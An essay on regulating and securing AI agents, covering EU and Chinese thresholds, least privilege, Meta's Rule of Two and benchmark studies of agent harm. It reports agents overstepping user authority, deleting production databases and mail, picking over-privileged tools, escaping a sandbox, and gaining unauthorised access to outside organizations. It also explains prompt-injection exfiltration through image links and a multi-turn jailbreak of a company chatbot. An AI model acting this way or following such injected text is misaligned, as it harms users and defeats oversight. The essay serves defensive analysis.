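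On August 31, 2026, the Commission applied these rules to ChatGPT. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and classed it as a search engine because it responds to users' queries and can search the web to do so. OpenAI got four months to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing the systemic risks of the service and its algorithms, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The duties also include independent audits.

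Designation now also has consequences under the AI Act. The omnibus gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The European Parliament and Council justify this partly by the "reach, impact and potential" of such services to cause large societal harms. The AI Office's assessment of such a system is to start with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires. A system with wide reach therefore has a different supervisor and gets more outside scrutiny, but its reach still doesn't make it high-risk.

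China has a much lower threshold for a narrower group of services. Five government agencies issued rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which interact with people in a human-like way, as companion chatbots do. The rules, adopted on April 10, 2026, took effect on July 15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary of the final text, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

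The lower Chinese figure is 1/450 of the European one. China also combines its user thresholds with a check at launch, so a new service doesn't go untested while it grows. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* lists two more triggers that were in the draft version, new technology that significantly changes the service and a possible risk to national security or the public interest.

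Configuration C's million users are far below the DSA threshold. Even 50 million users wouldn't be enough on their own, because an email agent is neither a platform nor a search engine. It might count as a search engine if it also answered questions from the web, as ChatGPT does. A million registered users would reach China's threshold for anthropomorphic services, but a plain mail assistant probably isn't one.

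### In favor of use and reach

A system with no permission to change anything can still do great damage, because people act on what it tells them. An applicant ranker affects hiring through the employer, and a credit score affects a loan through the bank. Permissions show only what the software can do directly, so a regulator has to ask what the output is used for to learn its indirect effects.

Knowing the purpose also makes a test easier to design. Nobody can say in general whether an email agent is accurate enough. Once the company says the agent will rank nurses for hospital jobs, testers can collect real applications, decide what counts as a wrong rejection and set a maximum rate of wrong rejections. Capability tests don't show whether the agent is accurate enough for this job, since a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser may still be unfair to applicants with foreign degrees.

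Reach matters because slight effects and rare faults add up across many users. A small slant in how a chatbot answers questions about an election could be serious if people across a continent use it. The companies that run such widely used services can also usually afford more testing than a startup with a hundred customers.

User counts are also easier to establish than capability. Like training compute, they come from a company's own records and don't depend on how a model performs in a test. OpenAI could declare how many people use ChatGPT's search feature just by counting them, but it had to build harder tests before it could rate Astra.

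Counting users isn't entirely simple, though, because the figures behind the DSA designations come from the companies themselves. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports 46.6 million users for Roblox. If Roblox had found grounds to exclude 4% of them, it would have fallen below the threshold. ChatGPT was well above it. OpenAI had earlier reported 120.4 million monthly users for the search feature, when the Commission was still considering whether ChatGPT was a search engine, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. The number was easy to verify, and the delay came from deciding ChatGPT's legal category.

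### Against use and reach

A list of purposes covers only the harms that its drafters foresaw. None of Annex III's eight areas covers an agent that loses a million people's mail, or one that an attacker tricks into forwarding invoices. The Act lets the Commission add uses and requires it to review the list every year, but general-purpose agents acquire new uses much faster. Providers also classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities, and have a clear incentive to describe a powerful agent as an ordinary office assistant. The draft guidelines would make such descriptions harder to get away with if the company also advertises high-risk uses, but they don't address a company that honestly sells an office assistant with far too many permissions.

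Rules triggered by user counts take effect late when a service grows fast. The DSA uses a six-month average, so a service whose audience grows by 20% a month has about 68 million users by the time its average reaches 45 million. If the Commission designates it that same day and the growth continues, the service has about 140 million users when its four months to comply run out. A lower threshold would help, as would a check before launch like China's.

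A more serious weakness is that counting users leaves out the other people a system affects. If a salesperson gives an agent a list of a million addresses and permission to send mail, the agent has only one user, but a bad instruction could reach a million people who never agreed to use it. A regulator could instead try to count the people an agent might affect, but that number depends on the agent's permissions and is much harder to verify than the number of accounts.

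The incidents of summer 2026 involved no users in the ordinary sense. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, a recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the EU AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

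Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company has never released to the public. If so, the ladder for models could cover such tests because it doesn't depend on the number of users. The DSA's threshold counts users, so it could not cover them, however many outside organizations the agents broke into.

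## The case for limiting permissions rather than relying on tests

If a company fears that its email agent will send invoices to strangers, it can test how often that happens, or it can remove the agent's permission to email strangers. Security engineers generally prefer to remove the permission. Expected harm is roughly the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it can do. Tests estimate the chance of a failure, while restricting permissions limits the damage even if the testers missed something.

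### Planning for failure

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. The principle applies even to well-written programs with no malicious purpose, because any program may contain an error, and the damage depends on what the program is allowed to access. Programs with few privileges also have fewer ways to interfere with one another.

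They also saw why testing can't replace limits on permissions. A secure system has to prevent every unauthorized use, and proving that it does would require anticipating every possible threat. Even a thousand blocked attacks are weak evidence that the system would block one nobody has tried yet.

Two terms in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary fit AI agents well. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. An email agent built on another company's model is a borrowed program. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. The approval step in configuration B is similar.

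### Why testing can't rule out prompt injection

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, traces the problem to the way language models take in text in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence, and it can't reliably identify which instructions come from someone entitled to give them.

Vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. If each emailed attack had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 14 emails and a 90% chance after 45, which cost almost nothing to send.

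Tests can also greatly overstate how well a defense works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks that adapted to the defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. In one method, an attacking model interacted with the defended system, observed its outputs and tried again. The study also included a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and the human attackers defeated all 12.

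These results show that how much a low attack success rate reveals about a defense depends on how persistent the attackers were. A company that had bought one of the 12 defenses because of its published results would have badly misjudged its risk. The results are over a year old, and they don't prove that a reliable defense is impossible.

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection on many commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Willison, the vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. Attackers could still trick the model, but they could no longer get the data out.

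### The Rule of Two

Willison advises against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with this "lethal trifecta" to collect private data and send it out. If any one of the three is missing, the attack fails.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

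- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this addition because the trifecta covers only data theft, and a hijacked agent can do worse. The rule also draws on the security documentation for Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, reports that since 2019 the documentation has included a rule that programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

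When a task needs all three of Meta's properties, the agent can start a new session with none of the earlier text in the model's context. If the task needs all three in one session, Meta says the agent must not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through either human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An agent may also switch properties partway through a session, but only in one direction. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

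The three configurations of the email agent come out as follows.

| | Untrustworthy input | Private data | Changes state or communicates externally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | Yes | Yes | No | Satisfies the rule |
| Configuration B | Yes | Yes | Sends only after approval, but files mail on its own | Satisfies it for sending, but not for filing |
| Configuration C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breaks the rule |

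Configuration A passes only if it has no way to communicate, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image or by giving the user a link to click. If A's summaries can display images from the web, an attacker could use a hidden instruction to get the agent to put an invoice number in an image's address. The attacker's server would receive the number as soon as the summary appeared on screen.

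In configuration B, a person checks each message before it goes out, which is one of the solutions Meta suggests for a hypothetical "Email-Bot". But filing mail also changes state. An attacker could make the agent move the bank's fraud warnings into a folder that nobody opens. Strictly applied, the rule would require a person to supervise filing too. The company might reasonably decide that this supervision isn't worth the trouble, since anybody can move a message back and Meta's aim is to prevent the most serious consequences.

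Configuration C has all three properties and no supervision. The company could restrict the agent to mail from trusted senders, though an attacker who takes over a colleague's account would still get through. Or it could let the agent write only to trusted recipients and take away permanent deletion. Removing access to private data isn't practical, because the agent needs that access to manage the mailbox.

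### What the rule leaves out

Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe". In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Suppose the company sets up an agent with an empty mailbox for public inquiries and lets it reply to anyone. The agent has no private data to leak, but a stranger could still get it to send fraudulent offers in the company's name.

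One of the rule's authors replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". The broad reading of the second property answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply because a developer must recognize every sensitive system in advance. The outgoing mail server in the example looks harmless to a developer who hasn't considered fraud.

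The rule also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. An agent that reads mail only from trusted colleagues and can delete it has two of the three properties, so it passes even if it regularly deletes the wrong messages. Meta acknowledges this and says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule doesn't account for reach either, so the result is the same whether an agent has ten users or a million. A company that follows the rule still needs tests to find out how often its agent makes mistakes.

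### Advice from OWASP and the cybersecurity agencies

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is OWASP's list of the most critical security risks for agents. OWASP says more than 100 experts contributed to it. The risks include failures that spread from one agent to the next, and agents that exploit people's trust to get them to do something unsafe.

The list comes with a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only the autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege would limit which mailboxes the email agent can open, and least agency would also limit what it decides for itself once it is in one. TechRepublic adds that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or another system, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. Attackers can exploit this confusion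 to gain further rights.

Government advice is stricter. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of its examples of an overly broad permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Taken literally, the advice would rule out even configuration A in most companies, because ordinary mailboxes contain sensitive material.

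Much of the guidance explains how to apply least privilege. Credentials should expire when a job is done. The system should check an agent's authority at every request, since an approval given at startup may be out of date by the time an attacker uses it. Agents must not change their own privileges. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

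The six agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs security patches and has write access to all the files on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. Testing whether it installs patches correctly would not have revealed the problem, but withholding permission to delete logs would have stopped it from destroying the evidence.

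The agencies put limits first partly because they consider current tests unreliable. Existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Until evaluations improve, the agencies advise organizations to prioritize containment and reversibility over efficiency. They still recommend attacking agents in tests, evaluating them at different levels of autonomy, and using the results to decide when to widen or withdraw the limited access that agents start with.

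In August 2026, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice. It also warned that an agent's ability to exploit software flaws or weak security controls can add to the risk. Even tight limits on permissions therefore don't remove the need for capability tests.

### What limits cost

People want an email agent because it can read any incoming mail, search old mail and send replies, so removing any of these abilities makes it less useful. Meta expects that some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Commercial pressure also favors fewer interruptions. In 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had switched the default on several subscription plans to "auto mode", in which its coding agent does more without asking.

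How much usefulness an agent loses when its permissions are limited depends on the design. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that divides an agent's work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other processes untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden combinations, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's message. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection, considered the paper an exception.

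For a narrow job, tight limits may have few drawbacks. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. The salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers and the reasons for any flags. Before each monthly run, the HR director authorizes a maximum total payment, and the hardware blocks anything outside the authorized terms. Because the agent never receives the salaries, an attacker who took it over couldn't make it reveal them.

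A good limit can even let an agent do more without approval. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, found that its developers were getting too many approval requests from coding assistants. It now lets developers use the assistants in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where the agent can run some commands without asking.

Limiting permissions helps least when an agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. An agent that answers customers has to write to people outside the company, and no permission setting can allow correct replies but block ones that promise the wrong refund. The company can cap the number of messages or the size of a refund, but it still has to test whether the replies are good.

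### Testing the limits themselves

A limit may not work as intended, so IMDA advises organizations to check by attempting actions that the agent shouldn't be able to take. Knovel ran this kind of test on City Developments Limited's internal chatbot, using seven accounts and four domains of company data, and found a gap in the limits.

A user's role and the domains open to that role determined what the user could see. An AI agent checked both before passing a request on to other agents, which retrieved the data. The chatbot generally withstood direct attacks. In a clean session, it also refused an indirectly worded request for data that the user had no right to see. But it complied when Knovel's testers made the same request after several turns of legitimate questions. The attack worked only when they combined the long conversation with the indirect wording.

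Seven accounts and four domains make only 28 combinations, few enough for a tester to try them all. If conventional software had checked the user's account against a table of rights before every retrieval, the wording of the question would not have mattered. Here the outcome evidently depended on how a language model understood the conversation, so the testers also had to try different ways of asking, which are unlimited. This is a good reason to follow IMDA's advice and enforce limits in conventional software wherever possible, since those limits still need testing but much less of it.

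Knovel's staff spent about 240 hours on the exercise, including a second round after the repairs, and City Developments spent about 50. The second round confirmed that the hole was closed. But the repairs had also made the chatbot treat questions about how it had reached its answers as out of scope, so it now refused to explain them.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, then at Hugging Face, go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give up to the machine. At the bottom level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the top level, the system writes and runs new code rather than being limited to a fixed set of tools. They argue that the risks to people, above all to their safety, increase with each level, and that nobody should build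 the top one. They favor partly autonomous systems that leave people some control.

One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and bomber crews ran to their planes. People then discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems, a check that an automatic response would not have included.

Autonomy does little harm without permissions. Feng and colleagues' agent with only a calculator is fully autonomous but poses no threat. An agent that writes and runs its own code is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but inside a well-built sandbox it may be less dangerous than configuration C, which writes no code and only sends and deletes mail. Keeping people in control also has limits. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

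This reply assumes the sandbox holds, but OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in the Hugging Face break-in. Mitchell and colleagues have a point about models that capable, because no list of permissions fully describes what such an agent can do. A ban on full autonomy would be too broad and too narrow for an email agent built on a modest model. It would stop the company from running configuration A unattended if the agent wrote its own code to sort the summaries, but allow configuration C as long as C used only the tools the company gave it.

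## Whether permissions predict harm

Testing agents in proportion to their permissions makes sense only if permissions predict harm. Many people in the field assume they do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size, because a system that only writes text has few direct side effects. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* builds on earlier work in which both the likelihood and severity of harm rise with an agent's agency.

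Permissions predict harm partly by definition. Configuration A can't delete mail, however poor its model is, so we don't need data to show that it will delete less than configuration C. For agents that do have dangerous permissions, it is an open question whether more permissions make harm more frequent or only more severe, and whether permissions matter more than the model and the task.

### What agents do in ordinary use

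Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call in context and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong, and 10 meant possible substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

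Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. These shares are reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions.

Tasks that only read data don't always have lower risk scores than tasks that write it. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications and 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency autonomously, although ranking these three tasks by write permission alone would have put the medical records last.

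People also loosen their own controls over time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Between October and January, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic takes the absence of jumps when new models came out as a sign that greater capability isn't the only reason for the growth.

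The study has serious limits. It covers one provider, and Claude assigned the scores. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Validation showed that Claude often saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for oversight are probably lower. Claude judged each API call separately, which hides harm that builds up over several calls. An agent that looks up an invoice and then sends an email may have done two harmless things or leaked the invoice. Anthropic also can't tell whether a trade was real or simulated, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

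Anthropic's risk scores estimate what could go wrong, but Anthropic didn't record whether harm occurred. This is the study's biggest limit as evidence on prediction, because it can show how many agents are in a position to do damage but not how many did any.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used a language model to sort them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyze it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools were 36% of those published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

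Download figures were available for only about a fifth of the servers that supply these tools, and a download doesn't show that any agent used the tool. The trend is still consistent with Anthropic's 0.8% figure, because most action tools do things like editing files, which people can usually undo. Write permission has become so common that an agent with it is no longer unusual.

### Experiments that change what an agent may do

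Few studies change permissions and nothing else. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) come close in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two open models a simulated bank with rules against transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger transfer to get around the limit. Each model got the same requests and rules with and without a working transfer tool, for 1,500 runs in all.

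In the paper's example, a model asked in a chat window to move $2,000 refused and cited the limit. With the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. Across all the runs with the tool, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rule in 63% of plain requests, and in 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B had no violations on plain requests but 76% on the reworded ones. (The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, but its results show Mistral giving rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of some kinds of request.)

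A model without a transfer tool can't make a transfer, so some increase was guaranteed. A more informative comparison is with a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, where Llama still attempted a violation 82% of the time on requests that required arithmetic. Taking away the permission prevented the harm but didn't change the propensity to attempt it. Both models are old and fairly weak, so the percentages probably don't apply to current agents.

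*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models inside four different coding products. Its 500 scenarios are ordinary requests with no attacker. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of the company's production credentials. The agent fails if it does something the user didn't authorize, such as deleting the credentials. OpenHands asks before continuing, and the other three are more permissive.

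| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of runs in which the agent overstepped. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, and OpenHands completed slightly more tasks, so asking doesn't seem to have reduced its task completion much. But the comparison is imperfect because the products differ in more than whether they ask, and Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out. Their automatic judge also overcounted failures, since people agreed with only 76% of the failures it flagged in a sample of runs.

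The model and the wording of the request also matter. Inside Claude Code, Sonnet overstepped more than twice as often as either rival model. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user had authorized, but did so 17.1% of the time when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. The agent's technical permissions were the same in both versions. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behavior, reports an average rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs.

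The largest set of experiments on current models is in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as 108 offline simulations. Nearly every simulation had a matching control that lacked only the feature blamed in the incident report. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of controls.

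About half of the simulations also ran with defenses taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The table totals the results for all five models. The last column shows the results when the simulation changed the hazard to get around the defense.

| Defense | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after the hazard changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a monitoring model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
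| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Each defense ran on a different mix of incidents, so only large differences between them are informative. Narrower permissions, in the second row, reduced harm, but they were much less effective when the check covered only one form of an action, such as a list of forbidden paths that left out another path to the same data. Confirmation got its perfect score with an ideal reviewer, who approved only what the task called for and never got tired. Even with that reviewer, GPT-5.6-luna finished 26% of its tasks, compared with 40% without any defense.

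Wang and colleagues also calculated that differences between simulations accounted for 75% of the variation in harm and differences between models for 2%. The 75% reflects the task, the data and the hidden hazard as well as the permissions, so it doesn't show how much permissions matter on their own. The 2% understates how much a model's generation matters, because all five models were current. Older or weaker models repeated 23 of the 51 simulated incidents that none of the five had repeated.

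### Unneeded permissions and second opinions

Unneeded permissions would be harmless if agents never used them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether they do. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the benchmark gives the agent six tools in each of 544 scenarios, each of which can complete the task alone. Three tools are standard. The other three grant broader access, change more than necessary or bypass a safeguard. In one setting, each standard tool fails on the first call with a temporary error and works on the next.

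Agents commonly chose more powerful tools even when weaker ones were available, and did so more often after the weaker tools temporarily failed. Prompting them to prefer the weaker tools helped only a little after such failures. An email agent that can either move mail to the trash or delete it permanently might therefore choose permanent deletion just because the trash tool was briefly unavailable. An extra permission can thus raise the chance of harm as well as the potential damage.

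Approval works differently, because it can leave the range of possible actions almost unchanged. *AuthorityLens* (2026) checked which of 599 outcomes OpenAI's Codex could bring about in each of its permission modes. "Full Access" allowed all 599, and the two more cautious modes allowed 597. But 279 outcomes needed approval from the user or another model in the cautious modes, while none did in Full Access. A scheme that only listed possible actions would treat these modes as practically identical.

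How much a second party helps depends on what it sees. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares ways of approving a coding agent's commands. With no approval, 19.7% of runs ended in harm. When a separate model saw evidence of what each command would do before approving it, that rate fell to 1.0%, and the model blocked no harmless commands. Showing the agent the effects afterwards, so that it could undo its own mistakes, did not reduce harm (21.2%), partly because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it. The result for approval in advance is encouraging for configuration B, where the approver sees the whole message before it is sent.

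*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 13.9% of runs in which they consulted the user and 21.7% of runs in which they didn't. But the agents decided when to consult the user, so the difference may partly reflect which situations prompted them to ask.

### Agents that know the risk and act anyway

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether a model that understands danger can safely hold dangerous permissions. It used 328 risky situations, each in three forms. First, the model read a short description, such as an agent freeing up disk space by deleting files without checking whether they matter, and said whether this was risky. Then it judged a full record of an agent doing it. Finally, it took over as the agent just before the risky step.

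The models recognized more than 98% of the risks in the descriptions and an average of 78.2% in the records. As agents, they acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases. More capable models were no better at acting safely on the risks they recognized, nor was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering.

Those last figures exaggerate how dangerous agents are in general. Tang and colleagues chose situations in which earlier agents had done something risky, and counted an action as safe only if another language model gave it the top score. A language model also simulated the tools. The gap between knowing and doing is more convincing, because all three tests used the same situations. It also suggested a remedy, which was to have a second copy of the model review each proposed action using a short summary of the situation. With this review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe action rose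 from 18.3% to 79.6%.

These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the only sign of danger appears on that screen. Even with extended thinking, the open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 17.5% to 51.9% of cases, compared with 70.9% to 91.6% without it. When the user's request included one sentence describing the hazard, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Proprietary models did harm far less often, but three of the five also failed to finish many harmless versions of the tasks.

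Wang and colleagues found much the same in their simulations of real accidents. They picked simulations that each model had repeatedly got wrong and added a note after every tool output naming the hazard and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would erase the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs. With a note of equal length that didn't mention the hazard, the five models' rates of harm stayed between 83% and 98%. But in nearly half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's harmful runs, even a warning about the hazard right before the harmful step didn't stop the model.

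In all of these tests, the agent's permissions stayed the same while its behavior changed greatly. A list of permissions is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will act harmfully, and so is a test of the model's knowledge.

### Four deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, even though the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. The agent was doing development work on the same database that the live site used, so narrower permissions were the obvious remedy. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, current models erased the live records in about half of the runs. With a temporary database, none of the 15 runs lost any records. A better product might also have helped, since Codex CLI and Claude Code both asked for permission in the simulation even though they were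 running unattended. More testing would have revealed the problem only if the testers had set up a shared database.

PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost its production database and all its backups in April 2026. According to an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted them after misinterpreting a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours. Qu and colleagues add that the agent didn't ask for confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the data.

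Separate credentials for the backups would have made the mistake much less damaging, though they wouldn't have prevented it. Experienced Claude Code users watch the agent and interrupt it, but that doesn't help when a deletion takes nine seconds. The company also had little room to choose a stronger model, because Opus 4.6 was among the strongest available. It could have learned from tests like those of Qu and colleagues that such agents overstep fairly often, but not that this one would do so that day.

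The third case resembles the email agent. A user of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, told it only to suggest which emails to delete. During a long session, the assistant condensed its earlier context to save space, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. Suggesting deletions requires only read permission, so a read-only account would have prevented the deletions. Testers might also have caught the fault, but only with a mailbox large enough to force the assistant to condense its context.

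Narrower permissions would have helped less in the fourth case. A user asked Anthropic's Cowork agent to reorganize documents, some of which existed only in Apple's cloud storage, with empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. It needed some permission to change files in order to move them, although a rule against permanent deletion might have saved the contents. A single realistic test would have revealed the problem, because both Codex CLI and Claude Code destroyed the files in all three of their runs. A better model would also have prevented the loss, since Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model that Wang and colleagues tested separately, no longer makes the mistake.

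### Severity, likelihood and the missing denominator

Permissions predict the severity of harm fairly well. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) rated 547 safety failures that users of coding agents had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and put 326 of them in the top two of five severity levels. Of the failures that happened while an agent was fixing a bug, which requires changing code, 65.1% were that severe. Failures in read-only tasks were mostly mild. People are more likely to report a lost database than a bad summary, so the percentages are probably too high, but the contrast between the two kinds of task is plausible.

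The evidence on likelihood is weaker. Teleport (2026) commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders and reports that 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI systems had an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges it needed. Teleport sells software for controlling access, so it has an interest in the result. Companies that are careless with permissions may also be careless in other ways that lead to incidents. Incidents may also influence the answers, because a company that has just lost a database is more likely to decide that its agent had too many privileges.

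The experiments are better evidence that permissions affect likelihood, since limiting tools and requiring approval both reduced harm. But harm rates for a single model also ranged from about 1% to over 25%, depending on the product built around it. The company can therefore tell from Configuration C's permissions that a failure could permanently destroy mail, but it has to test to find out whether to expect one failure a year or one an hour.

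Incident reports can't establish whether permissions predict harm without a count of the agents that caused no trouble. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In Wang and colleagues' larger catalog, incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase could mean that agents became more dangerous, or only that many more people were using them.

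Incident rates can't be calculated by taking the missing denominator from another source. Coding agents account for about a third of Wang and colleagues' incidents but nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Combining these figures would make coding agents look safer than the average agent, but the gap more likely arises because the two sources cover different agents and periods.

The reports also need checking. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 they collected, and found that human error was to blame in a widely reported case of an agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show.

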